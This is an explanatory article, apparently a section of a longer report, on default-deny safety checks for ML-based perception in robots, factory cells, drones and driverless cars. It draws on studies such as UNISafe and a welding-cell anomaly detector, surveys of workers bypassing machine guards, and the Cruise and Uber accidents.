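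The untrusted verdict in the table could come from the perception monitor, a newer component that checks the perception software and its messages. NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core* says this verdict covers the whole perception system, not a single camera. When the verdict is "invalid", the reference decision makers log incoming events but do not use them for decisions. The *Release Notes* state that such a fault suppresses decisions instead of commanding a safe state. They add that NVIDIA has not validated this behaviour for safety use and that users can leave the monitor out.

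A single bad camera causes the opposite problem in this example. The robot system merges several cameras into one view from above, and the merged readings cannot be traced to individual cameras. An invalid verdict for one camera therefore does not make the merged readings untrusted, and the decision maker keeps using them even though part of the view may come from a fogged lens. The system latches only if all the safety-relevant cameras fail.

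The underlying mistake is to use one rule for two kinds of reading. A reading of "safe" gives the robot permission to work, and if its source is doubtful, the permission should go. A reading of "critical" takes permission away. Doubt about its source is a poor reason to ignore it, since a needless stop usually costs little. In a default-deny design, both untrusted readings lead to refusal:

| Reading | Trusted source | Untrusted source |
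|---|---|---|
| Person far away | Work normally | Slow down or stop |
| Person close | Stop | Stop |

Skipping an untrusted reading is the same as refusing only if the machine is already in its safe state. If the decision maker skips every reading, a stopped robot stays stopped, but a moving robot keeps moving.

The forklift example has a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the gate camera fogs up for half a minute, the monitor marks its output as invalid, and a worker walks into the trailer during that time. The camera may still detect the crossing through the fog, but the decision maker discards the event. When the lens clears, the camera reports that the restricted area is empty, the count is still 0, and the decision maker mutes the safety function. The latch does not come on because the other cameras were working. A second camera could prevent this if its view overlapped enough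 to capture the crossing. A stricter decision maker would treat the count as unknown once the gate camera's output became invalid, and would leave the safety function on until someone had checked the trailer.

An engineer could make the robot's permission expire. The decision maker would repeat "normal" several times a second, and the receiver would stop the robot after, say, three empty windows. A person walks about half a metre in that time. However, a network delay of a third of a second would also stop the robot, so a factory with an unreliable network would have many false alarms.

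The example code in the *Integration Guide* also lets a harmless reading overwrite a critical one, because each usable reading replaces the command from the one before it. If the first reading shows a person at 0.8 m and the next shows somebody else at 5 m, the resulting command is "normal". The receiver gives priority to the most cautious command it gets, but "stop" never reaches it. The *Integration Guide* warns that sending a separate command for each reading could cause the same problem, and tells engineers to work out one command for the whole batch. The full reference program may handle this correctly, but anyone who starts from the printed code should change it to keep the most cautious command.

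A correct decision can also fail to reach the machine. If the forklift's receiver does not acknowledge a command within 3 seconds, the software logs a warning, and it does not automatically retry messages it failed to send. NVIDIA says this situation requires external safety measures. For a machine that can hurt people, that means protection at the machine, such as a controller that stops the machine when commands stop arriving.

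### Planning while the fallback is still possible

A stopped robot or a forklift with its safety function on can wait for an operator, but a flying drone cannot. If its vision system fails over a city, it has to land somewhere, and landing at once could put it in a tree or on a road. A car on a motorway has a similar problem.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, deal with this by choosing the machine's normal route so that a safe fallback always exists. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The Fallback-Safe controller makes two plans at each step. One uses the vision system and continues the task. The other must bring the machine to safety within a fixed number of steps, using only the measurements that remain reliable when vision fails,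 such as those from motion sensors. If the task plan would leave no such fallback, the controller changes it just enough to allow one.

The fallback has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without its vision system. Let x be the machine's state, g(x) what it can still measure, π the rule that turns those measurements into control signals, and w a disturbance such as wind. If f gives the next state, the condition is that

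f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in the recovery set

for every state x in the set and every disturbance w within known limits. A drone that has landed with its motors off meets this condition, because it stays on the ground and no longer needs to avoid other aircraft. Hovering might not, since the drone could drift into a building that it cannot see.

Suppose a hypothetical drone flies at 10 metres a second and can steer accurately for 3 seconds after it loses its vision. It can then reach a landing place up to 30 metres away. If its vision fails halfway across a river 80 metres wide, the nearest bank is 40 metres away, and a controller that plans a fallback only after the failure can't keep the drone out of the water. The Fallback-Safe controller would cross where the river is less than 60 metres wide, or fly fast enough to reach a bank in time.

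The controller also has to allow for small errors while the vision system works normally. The engineer sets a limit on the error in the estimated position and speed, and treats anything larger as a failure. A larger limit means the machine must always keep further away from obstacles, while a smaller one makes it start the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate a novelty score with conformal prediction to detect failures. The methods in the previous section used successful runs to limit false alarms, but this one uses example runs that include failures of the vision system to bound the chance that the machine leaves its safe operating limits at any time during a run. The guarantee holds even if the novelty score is poor, though the machine then starts its fallback more often than necessary. The example runs must resemble the new conditions for the guarantee to hold. The researchers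 have in mind cases such as an aircraft that trained on American runways and makes some trial runs in Europe before it enters service there.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in a realistic flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained only on clear mornings used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line and which way it was pointing. In 20 demonstration runs with an ordinary controller, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became bad, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. They report that the new method could guarantee safety with few false alarms, and that calibrating it took orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the network. In another simulation, the method kept a drone within reach of safe landing places.

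The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The remaining sensors must stay accurate, the disturbances must stay within the assumed limits, and the controller must have an accurate model of how the machine moves. A fault that disabled the camera and the motion sensors together would break the first assumption. All the tests were simulations, where the researchers could ensure that these conditions held.

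A later paper by Sinha and others, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), addresses the choice between several fallbacks. A fast detector flags an unusual scene, and a slower language model then assesses whether the scene matters and which fallback is suitable. The controller keeps several fallbacks available while the language model runs. Seo and colleagues instead have the robot learn its fallback.

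### A fallback that caused harm

Pulling over is a common fallback for a driverless car because it gets the car out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, this fallback made an accident in San Francisco much worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

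Exponent, an engineering firm commissioned to investigate the accident, found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which made the taxi pull over instead of staying where it was. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. Cruise later recalled its 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

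This was a missed hazard. The software gave a wrong verdict about the collision instead of returning "unknown", so a default-deny rule for the collision type would not have helped.

A rule for the fallback itself might have helped more. Once the taxi had stopped, pulling over was a new movement that needed its own evidence of safety. Under default-deny, the taxi would have moved again only after confirming that nobody was underneath or beside it. The cameras and software may be unable to confirm that after a collision, and if so the taxi should stay put until a person has looked. A stationary taxi blocks a lane and could be hit from behind, but on a city street that risk is usually much smaller than the risk of driving with someone under the car.

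Sinha and colleagues allow the fallback to use only information that stays reliable after the perception system fails. The taxi's manoeuvre did not meet that standard because it depended on the software that had lost track of the pedestrian.

### Checks before the machine runs

An engineer can try the following with a dummy in place of a person and with a separate emergency stop at hand.

| Stage | What to try | Safe result |
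|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Start with a camera covered, then with the camera monitor missing | The machine refuses to run both times |
| Silence | While the machine is moving, cut each connection and stop each program in turn | The machine reaches its safe state before a person could reach the danger area |
| Partial failure | Disable one camera and move the dummy through the area it covers | The machine loses any permission that depends on that camera |
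| Untrusted warning | Mark a source as untrusted while it reports the dummy close to the machine | The machine stops |
| Recovery | Repair the fault with the dummy still in the area | The machine stays in its safe state and does not rely on an old count |
| Release | Restart each program while the latch is on | The latch stays on until a person has inspected the area and released it |
| Moving fallback | Put the dummy in the path of the fallback manoeuvre | The machine stays where it is or uses another fallback that is safe |

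## What tests in factories and on robots have found

The welding cell in the earlier examples is part of a working production line. Fernández-Iglesias and colleagues, from the University of Valladolid and the company WIP by Lear, published results from it in December 2025. In their test pictures, the check always distinguished a clear cell from one with a person inside, and it did almost as well with kinds of object absent from its training data. Checks for robots and for general photographs have had much more mixed results.

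### Learning what a clear cell looks like

Over 12 consecutive days, the researchers collected 2,912 pictures of the cell in safe operation and 3,224 with people inside, varying the brightness of the cell's LED lights. A clear cell can look very different from one minute to the next because the robots, belts and cables move and the welding produces smoke, sparks and small flames. The pictures with people show mechanics and programmers setting up the machine, along with some posed scenes in which machinery partly hides a person. Another 699 pictures, all kept for the test, show seven kinds of object that maintenance workers might leave behind.

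They decided against an autoencoder, which would have learned only from pictures of the clear cell. It tends to rebuild such varied scenes too smoothly, so they expected persistent false alarms. It also could not prioritize a person's foot over a drill of the same size.

Instead, they trained a network to turn each picture into two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a plane. Training compares pictures in pairs. If D is the squared distance between two points, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

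- D if both pictures show a clear cell or both show people
- max(0, 2 − D) if one shows a clear cell and the other shows people.

Pictures of the clear cell gather in a tight cluster, and pictures with people move away from it until the squared distance is at least 2.

A second stage fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the points for 208 more pictures of the clear cell that were not used to train the network. It then scores each new picture by how improbable its point is under that mixture. A picture of a drill can get a high score even if the network has never seen anything like it, as long as its point lands outside the cluster. The design is default-deny if the machine stops whenever the score is above a threshold.

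The researchers tried six networks. For each one, all 162 test pictures with people, including some that showed only part of a foot, lay farther from the cluster than any of the 146 test pictures of the clear cell. Any threshold between the two groups gives 100% accuracy on these pictures.

Even so, 162 pictures are few for a safety claim. If they were independent, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the check misses fewer than about 1.8% of people. If somebody is inside the cell at one start in 1,000, a miss rate of 1.8% would leave a person inside at 1.8 of every 100,000 accepted starts, nearly twice the limit of 1 in 100,000 worked out earlier for this kind of cell.

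The results for objects depended much more on the network. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect check.

| In the cell | Test pictures | Best single network | Lowest of the six networks | Best pair of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 162 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Box | 263 | 1.0000 | 0.9989 | 1.0000 |
| Brush | 180 | 0.9983 | 0.6725 | 1.0000 |
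| Black chair | 104 | 1.0000 | 0.9992 | 1.0000 |
| White chair | 85 | 1.0000 | 0.9983 | 1.0000 |
| Wire | 36 | 0.9809 | 0.8243 | 0.9874 |
| Stairs | 17 | 1.0000 | 0.7703 | 1.0000 |
| Drill | 14 | 0.9626 | 0.3852 | 1.0000 |

The best pair combines the points from two networks, so an object that one network overlooks can still stand out in the other. Loose wires remained hard to detect because the robot's own cables appear in many positions in a clear cell. The paper's headline average of 0.9984 for seven kinds of object also includes the perfect score for people. Without people, the average is 0.9982, which is the figure in the paper's conclusion.

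All six networks scored perfectly on people, but one scored 0.3852 on drills, so success on the hazard in the training data is a poor guide to success on other hazards. For the same reason, the best pair's scores are somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried seven pairs and identified the best from these same test results, but an engineer with no pictures of stray objects would have had no basis for that choice.

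### What the area under the curve leaves out

An engineer draws a precision–recall curve for wires by ranking the 36 pictures with wires and the 146 clear pictures from most to least unusual, then moving the refusal threshold through the ranking one picture at a time. Each threshold gives a precision, the share of refused pictures that contain wires, and a recall, the share of wire pictures that are refused. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and it equals 1 only if every wire picture ranks above every clear one.

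The area summarises every possible threshold, but the machine has to use one. Two quite different rankings would both give wires an area of 0.987:

- One clear picture ranks above 14 of the 36 wire pictures. A threshold that catches every wire then refuses 1 of the 146 clear pictures, or 0.7%.
- One wire picture ranks below 30 clear pictures, and every other wire picture ranks above all the clear ones. A threshold that catches every wire then refuses 30 clear pictures, or 21%.

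The number of needless stops could therefore differ by a factor of 30 for the same area. The paper does not report how many clear pictures the check refuses at a fixed threshold.

Precision also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose a threshold catches all 36 wires and refuses 4 clear pictures, for a precision of 90%. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 requests to start the cell came while something was inside. The same threshold would refuse all 10 hazards and about 27 of the 990 valid outputs, so precision would fall to 27%.

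An area of exactly 1 also gives limited assurance, because there were so few test pictures. At 95% confidence, a threshold that caught all 14 drills could still miss up to 19% of drills in general, and one that refused none of the 146 clear pictures could still refuse up to 2% of clear pictures in use. If the check runs only when the press starts, a 2% rate means one false refusal in 50 starts. The researchers' system can also check the cell continuously, 20 times a second, and the same rate would then mean a false refusal every 2.5 seconds on average.

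The researchers did look at one likely cause of false alarms, people walking past outside the fence. They replaced small patches of pictures with matching patches from a clear scene and measured how far the point moved. Removing a person outside the cell moved it by less than 0.001, compared with 0.19 for a person inside and 1.05 for a brush. This suggests that passers-by would rarely stop the machine, though the comparison used only four pictures.

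Changes in lighting are a bigger worry. The researchers warn that ageing lamps or direct sunlight could affect the results, and 12 days is too short to include a change of season. They also expect trouble with small but dangerous objects, such as a cigarette lighter or a piece of cloth. If the layout of the cell changes, the factory has to record new pictures, including some with people inside.

### Connecting the check to the safety circuit

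The check runs on an industrial computer beside the existing safety equipment. It can stop a machine that the doors and emergency stops would allow to run, but it cannot start one that they have stopped. If it misses a drill, the cell is still as well protected as it was before it had the camera, unless workers have started to rely on the camera instead of looking inside.

The computer sends its verdict to a safety-rated input on the cell's controller. When the circuit opens, a relay module sends the stop signal to the robot, press and conveyor belts. The controller also checks a bit in its memory that the computer must change every 20 milliseconds. This check detects a stopped computer much sooner than the heartbeats in NVIDIA's design, which take 20 seconds or more. But a working computer with a frozen camera could keep changing the bit, so the system would still need to check the time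 stamp on each picture.

After a refusal, a worker can open a heat map on a touch screen to see which part of the picture caused it. This should make it easier to find a small object and recognise a false alarm.

The researchers chose continuous checking for this cell because the conveyor belts leave two openings that someone could reach or throw an object through. They consider one check at each start enough for a fully fenced cell. They have installed the system in a factory, where it was still being validated when they published the paper.

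### When the unknown is a person

The unfamiliar input can also be a person. In their bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a prototype gate for an area with a rotating machine. They carried out the project with the research institute RISE. A camera films whoever approaches, and the gate unlocks only if the model recognises an authorised person with at least 95% confidence. Under this default-deny rule, the gate stays locked if the model identifies an unauthorised person, returns "unknown" or has lower confidence.

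The model learned from 1,800 pictures in four classes. Three classes were individual people, and the fourth, "unknown", contained backgrounds, objects and visual noise. The best versions classified about 97% of the test pictures correctly, but these came from the same collection as the training pictures. The two students acknowledge that the data does not represent the range of strangers who might approach, such as visitors, contractors and children. An "unknown" class recognises only the kinds of unknown included in its training data, and a stranger's face may well look more like one of the three known faces than like an empty corridor.

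The students wanted the gate to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people. But the model checks ten or more frames a second, and each person has about 15 seconds to be recognised. If each frame has a 1% chance of a mistake and one mistake can unlock the gate, a stranger who stands there for 150 frames gets in 78% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a target for people has to be tested on whole visits rather than single frames.

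The prototype originally logged every attempt. The database grew too fast, so the students changed it to store only the attempts the model classified as authorised. That keeps a record of possible missed hazards but loses the refusals, which an owner would need in order to count false alarms.

In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a project of two German research institutes, a learned model distinguishes people from driverless transport vehicles around a robot arm. The arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when someone enters a middle zone and stops when someone comes close. Conventional motion detection, which doesn't need to recognise people, runs alongside the model to catch anyone who is partly hidden or looks unfamiliar, for example in protective clothing.

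Motion detection is a useful second check because a person in an unfamiliar suit still moves, but it would miss someone standing still or a drill on the floor. The transport vehicles also move, and the arm is supposed to keep its speed near them. The system relies on the learned model to tell it when to ignore movement, so if the model mistakes a person for a vehicle, both detectors could fail to protect that person. Fraunhofer IKS does not say how the system handles this case, and it gives no rates of false alarms or missed people.

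### Making a robot avoid what it cannot predict

A welding press can wait when its check returns "unknown", but a robot arm already pulling a block out of a tower may knock the tower over whether it continues or stops. The arm therefore needs to avoid getting into that position. UNISafe, a method Seo and colleagues published in 2025, does this by treating unpredictable situations as ones the robot must not enter.

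It builds on an earlier method called LatentSafe. Both use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description of the current state and predicts how an action will change that state. Another model learns from recorded failures to give each state a safety margin, which is negative if something has gone wrong. The robot can then predict the results of its actions without trying them.

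A world model makes predictions even about situations its training data didn't cover. The researchers give the example of a simulated car whose training data never included one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. LatentSafe would treat such an action as safe.

UNISafe adds a measure of uncertainty, which is the disagreement between several small networks (five in the robot experiments) that each predict the next state. If z is the state, ℓ(z) its learned safety margin, u the disagreement and ε the threshold, the new margin is

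min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. The robot must avoid any state whose margin is negative. Take κ = 1 and ε = 0.5. A state with a learned margin of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.2 gets a margin of 0.3, so the robot may enter it. If the disagreement rises to 0.9, the margin becomes −0.4, and the state counts as a failure even though the learned margin still looks good. This is default-deny written as a formula.

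The method also looks ahead. Apart from a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is

V(z) = min{margin of z, highest V that any action can reach next}.

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid a failure or an unknown state. At each step, the filter predicts what V would be after the proposed action. It allows the action if V is above a small positive limit, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest predicted V.

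The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The task counts as unfinished if time runs out before the arm succeeds or fails. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
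| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe halved failures compared with no filter and completed more tasks. In this case, treating the unknown as forbidden prevented little useful work, because many of the actions UNISafe replaced would have ended in failure. However, it replaced more than a third of all actions, and one run in five still failed, which would be far too many for a machine that could hurt someone.

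The filter trained only on successful runs resembles a check trained only on valid cases, since all failures are unfamiliar to it. It failed in 28% of runs, compared with 20% for UNISafe, which was also trained on examples of failure. Training on failures therefore seems to help even when the filter already rejects unfamiliar states.

The total-uncertainty version measures the spread of the networks' predictions without separating lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. A sliding block moves partly at random, so this version can reject states that were well covered in the model's training. Compared with standard UNISafe, it had 2 fewer failures and 20 more unfinished tasks per 100 runs. That trade is worthwhile only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task, and the difference of 2 failures is small enough to be due to chance.

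With blocks of different size, weight and friction, the failure rate rose from 20% to 22% with UNISafe and was 49% with LatentSafe. When a different program controlled the arm on these harder blocks, runs failed slightly more often with LatentSafe (62%) than with no filter (58%). UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 31%, but another 31% of the tasks were left unfinished.

### Moving the threshold and adding examples

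To find out how much the threshold matters, the researchers used a simulated car whose true safe and unsafe states they could calculate. The training data contained only safe driving, so all the unsafe states were unfamiliar. They set the threshold, ε, by conformal calibration and then tried values 0.3 higher and 0.3 lower.

| Threshold | Safe states refused | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
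| Calibrated − 0.3 (stricter) | 15% | 4% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Calibrated + 0.3 (looser) | 2% | 57% |

Loosening the threshold lowered the false alarm rate by 5 percentage points but raised the missed hazard rate by 52. Tightening it roughly doubled the false alarms and prevented almost no additional misses. The calibrated value was a good compromise here. If the right threshold for a machine like this is uncertain, setting it a little too strict is much safer than setting it too loose.

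The advantage of refusing unknown states also depends on how many hazards the training data covers. In another version of the experiment, the researchers started with 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger and added runs of random driving, some of which ended in a crash. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states refused. Guessing would score 0.50.

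| Random runs added | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate. By then the data covered most of the ways this simple car could fail. A factory can't stage hundreds of accidents to get the same coverage, so its data is more likely to resemble that in the first few rows.

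### Pulling blocks from a real tower

The researchers also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player takes a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement that did not touch the tower. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each knocked the tower over. With LatentSafe filtering the actions, 82% of the replays still ended in failure, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

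The replays are the most direct evidence that the method works on a physical machine, but they don't show whether it allows safe movements. Every replay was a sequence that should have been interrupted, so a filter that blocked all movement would have scored perfectly. A person also controlled the arm with UNISafe running and could make careful, safe movements freely, but the researchers don't report how often the filter intervened needlessly in that trial.

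The UNISafe tests used a single arrangement of blocks. UNISafe cannot protect a tower with a completely different arrangement, though it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar. A further rule for such cases makes the robot halt and ask for help if even its backup action leads to a state that the model cannot predict. The robot kept working when the target block's colour changed and halted when the scene changed much more.

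### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe depends on disagreement between its networks, so it can miss a hazard when they all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks had all learned from the slower car, and their disagreement about where it would be stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

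Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the world model has just been. After each step, their filter compares the predicted state with the state it infers from the new camera image, and calls the distance between them the error. It then works as follows:

1. Add the latest error to a list of recent ones.
2. Choose a radius q large enough to cover most of the errors on the list, up to a fixed maximum.
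3. Predict the next state, and search all states within q of it for the one with the lowest safety value.
4. Replace the proposed action if that lowest value is at or below the safety limit.

While the predictions are accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely interferes. When they become inaccurate, the radius grows and the filter assumes a worse outcome. The filter adjusts the radius toward a target share of errors outside it, 20% in the experiments. An error outside the radius changes the next radius four times as much as an error inside it, so the filter becomes cautious faster than it relaxes. It starts with the maximum radius because it has no earlier errors to use. On the slippery surface, the filter steered the car away in time.

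The researchers then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. They also tested the filters with delayed camera images and with a world model whose time steps were too long or too short. In these tests, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the state as unknown and stalled. The adaptive filter completed the most tasks.

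Which filter is better under those conditions depends on how much harm a stall does. Cao and Bansal themselves point out that a failure cannot be undone, whereas an unfinished task leaves everything intact, so an owner who can tolerate a stalled robot might still prefer UNISafe.

They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using recordings of both successful and failed throws. When the camera images were ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the adaptive one. Old images look normal, so they would not make the outputs of UNISafe's networks diverge. Comparing each image's time stamp with the clock would be a simpler remedy for this fault, but it would not help with others, such as a slippery floor.

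The adaptive filter does not avoid states just because they are unfamiliar. It becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong. That works if the first error is small and leaves time to react, as it did for the car. It would be little use on a welding press, where the first sign of a wrong prediction could be an injury. For this kind of machine, it is still safer to rule out unfamiliar states in advance.

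The paper also proves a limit on how often the errors can fall outside the radius, but the limit is loose. For a run of 100 steps with the settings from the tomato experiment, the limit is 62% of the errors, and it holds with 75% probability. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### Three monitors on 79 sets of images

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) reported the most discouraging result in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on 79 sets of images and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing. One monitor tried to rebuild each image and flagged those it rebuilt badly. Another used the boxes described earlier, drawn around a network's activations, and the third, ODIN, used an adjusted version of the network's confidence.

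The images were German and Belgian traffic signs and everyday photographs. Some sets contained classes the network had not been trained on, and others contained images altered with snow, fog, noise or deliberate manipulation. The researchers scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and negative for results worse than guessing. For the new classes, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23.

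Although results were at chance level overall, the monitor that rebuilt images did better in some conditions. It scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and 0.47 on everyday photographs in heavy fog, but −0.28 on traffic signs in heavy fog. Someone who had tested it only on snowy signs would have badly overestimated it.

The monitors also lowered scores on familiar images. The network alone scored 0.96 on ordinary German traffic signs, but between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers. On everyday photographs, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Most of the cancelled answers on the traffic signs must have been correct, since the network alone made few mistakes on them.

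Part of the explanation is the threshold. The researchers set every threshold using only familiar images, because a real system would not know in advance what unfamiliar images it would meet. This worked badly for ODIN, which deliberately flattens the network's confidence. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, every ODIN score lies close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny error in it can change the verdict on nearly every image. In the tests with German signs, ODIN gave nearly every image the same verdict.

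The welding-cell study avoids this problem by reporting an area under a curve, which requires no threshold. Its task is also easier, because a fixed camera films one machine under controlled lights. A new object changes a scene the model has learned in detail, whereas a traffic sign can appear against any background, in any weather.

The benchmark is limited because it used a small, old network with about 100,000 parameters and ran all its tests on single images instead of a working machine. Some of the published error rates are also inconsistent. In the test of German signs against everyday photographs, they imply that unfamiliar images made up about 80% of the data for two of the monitors and 17% for ODIN, although all three were tested on the same images. The separate rates of false alarms and misses are therefore less reliable than the overall scores.

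The later tests described in earlier sections also had mixed results. The SPROUT wrapper worked well on some kinds of photograph and poorly on others, and the three runway monitors together did only slightly better than rejecting images at random.

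## How false alarms and attackers undermine a strict check

In the earlier examples, a needless stop of the welding cell costs €50 in lost production. That figure may be too low, because when a check often stops the machine for nothing, workers may bypass or ignore it, and designers may weaken it to keep the machine moving. An attacker can also trigger refusals on purpose.

With the medium threshold in the earlier example, the check refuses 44 of every 1,000 requests to start the cell, and 35 of those refusals are false alarms. A worker who goes to look finds no hazard in about four out of five cases. If hazards were ten times rarer, that would rise to about 39 out of 40. A robot that runs its check on every camera frame can produce hundreds of false refusals in a shift.

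### Workers who defeat machine guards

People often bypass ordinary guards such as fences, interlocked doors and light barriers. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a study in which research institutes of the German accident insurers collected 940 questionnaires from safety experts and examined 202 cases of tampering in detail. The experts estimated that metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of their protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%.

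The experts most often named clearing machine faults and setting up the machine as tasks that make tampering necessary. Some guards hide the process that a worker needs to watch, and some machines can't run in certain modes unless somebody defeats the guard. Lüken and colleagues add that bypassing speeds up the work and often has no consequences for the person who does it. Operators also rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did. Newer machines have the same problem, which KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes to a lack of safe ways to set up, adjust and troubleshoot them.

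The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) ran a newer survey between 2020 and 2022 and published it in 2024 as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Workplaces | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What the percentages count | Protective devices | Machines |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
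| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two surveys count different things in different workplaces, so the lower total does not show that bypassing has declined. In wood and metal companies, the newer estimate is 39.6% of machines. Both surveys rely on experts' estimates, and DGUV recruited many respondents at trade fairs and through social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the subject.

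About a quarter of the DGUV respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company where they worked or advised. Half knew of a case where a manager was aware of the bypass. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate that such tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV says people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. Respondents also chose "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that can tell people from machinery, as the best way to prevent bypassing. A learned check could therefore reduce bypassing, but only if it rarely hinders work.

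These surveys don't measure the effect of false alarms, since a fence hinders work even when it functions perfectly. They do show what many workers do with a safeguard that is in their way, and the earlier figures for the cell show how much that could matter. With the medium threshold, the check misses 1 of the 10 hazards in 1,000 requests. If workers bypass it for a share b of the starts, at random, the expected number of missed hazards is

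1 × (1 − b) + 10 × b = 1 + 9b.

The loose threshold misses 3 hazards but causes 15 false alarms instead of 35. If nobody bypasses the loose check, it is safer than the medium one when b exceeds 2/9 (22%). The real limit is probably lower, because workers don't bypass checks at random. In the DGUV survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards. During troubleshooting, somebody is likely to be inside the machine or to leave a drill there.

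### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to work out what its software had done.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it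 unless it was directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
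| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Fully |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but only the last prediction showed her crossing into the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around an object it assumed would stay still. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

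The software now recognised an emergency, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in any situation that required very hard braking, so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it worried that false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The worry had some basis. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

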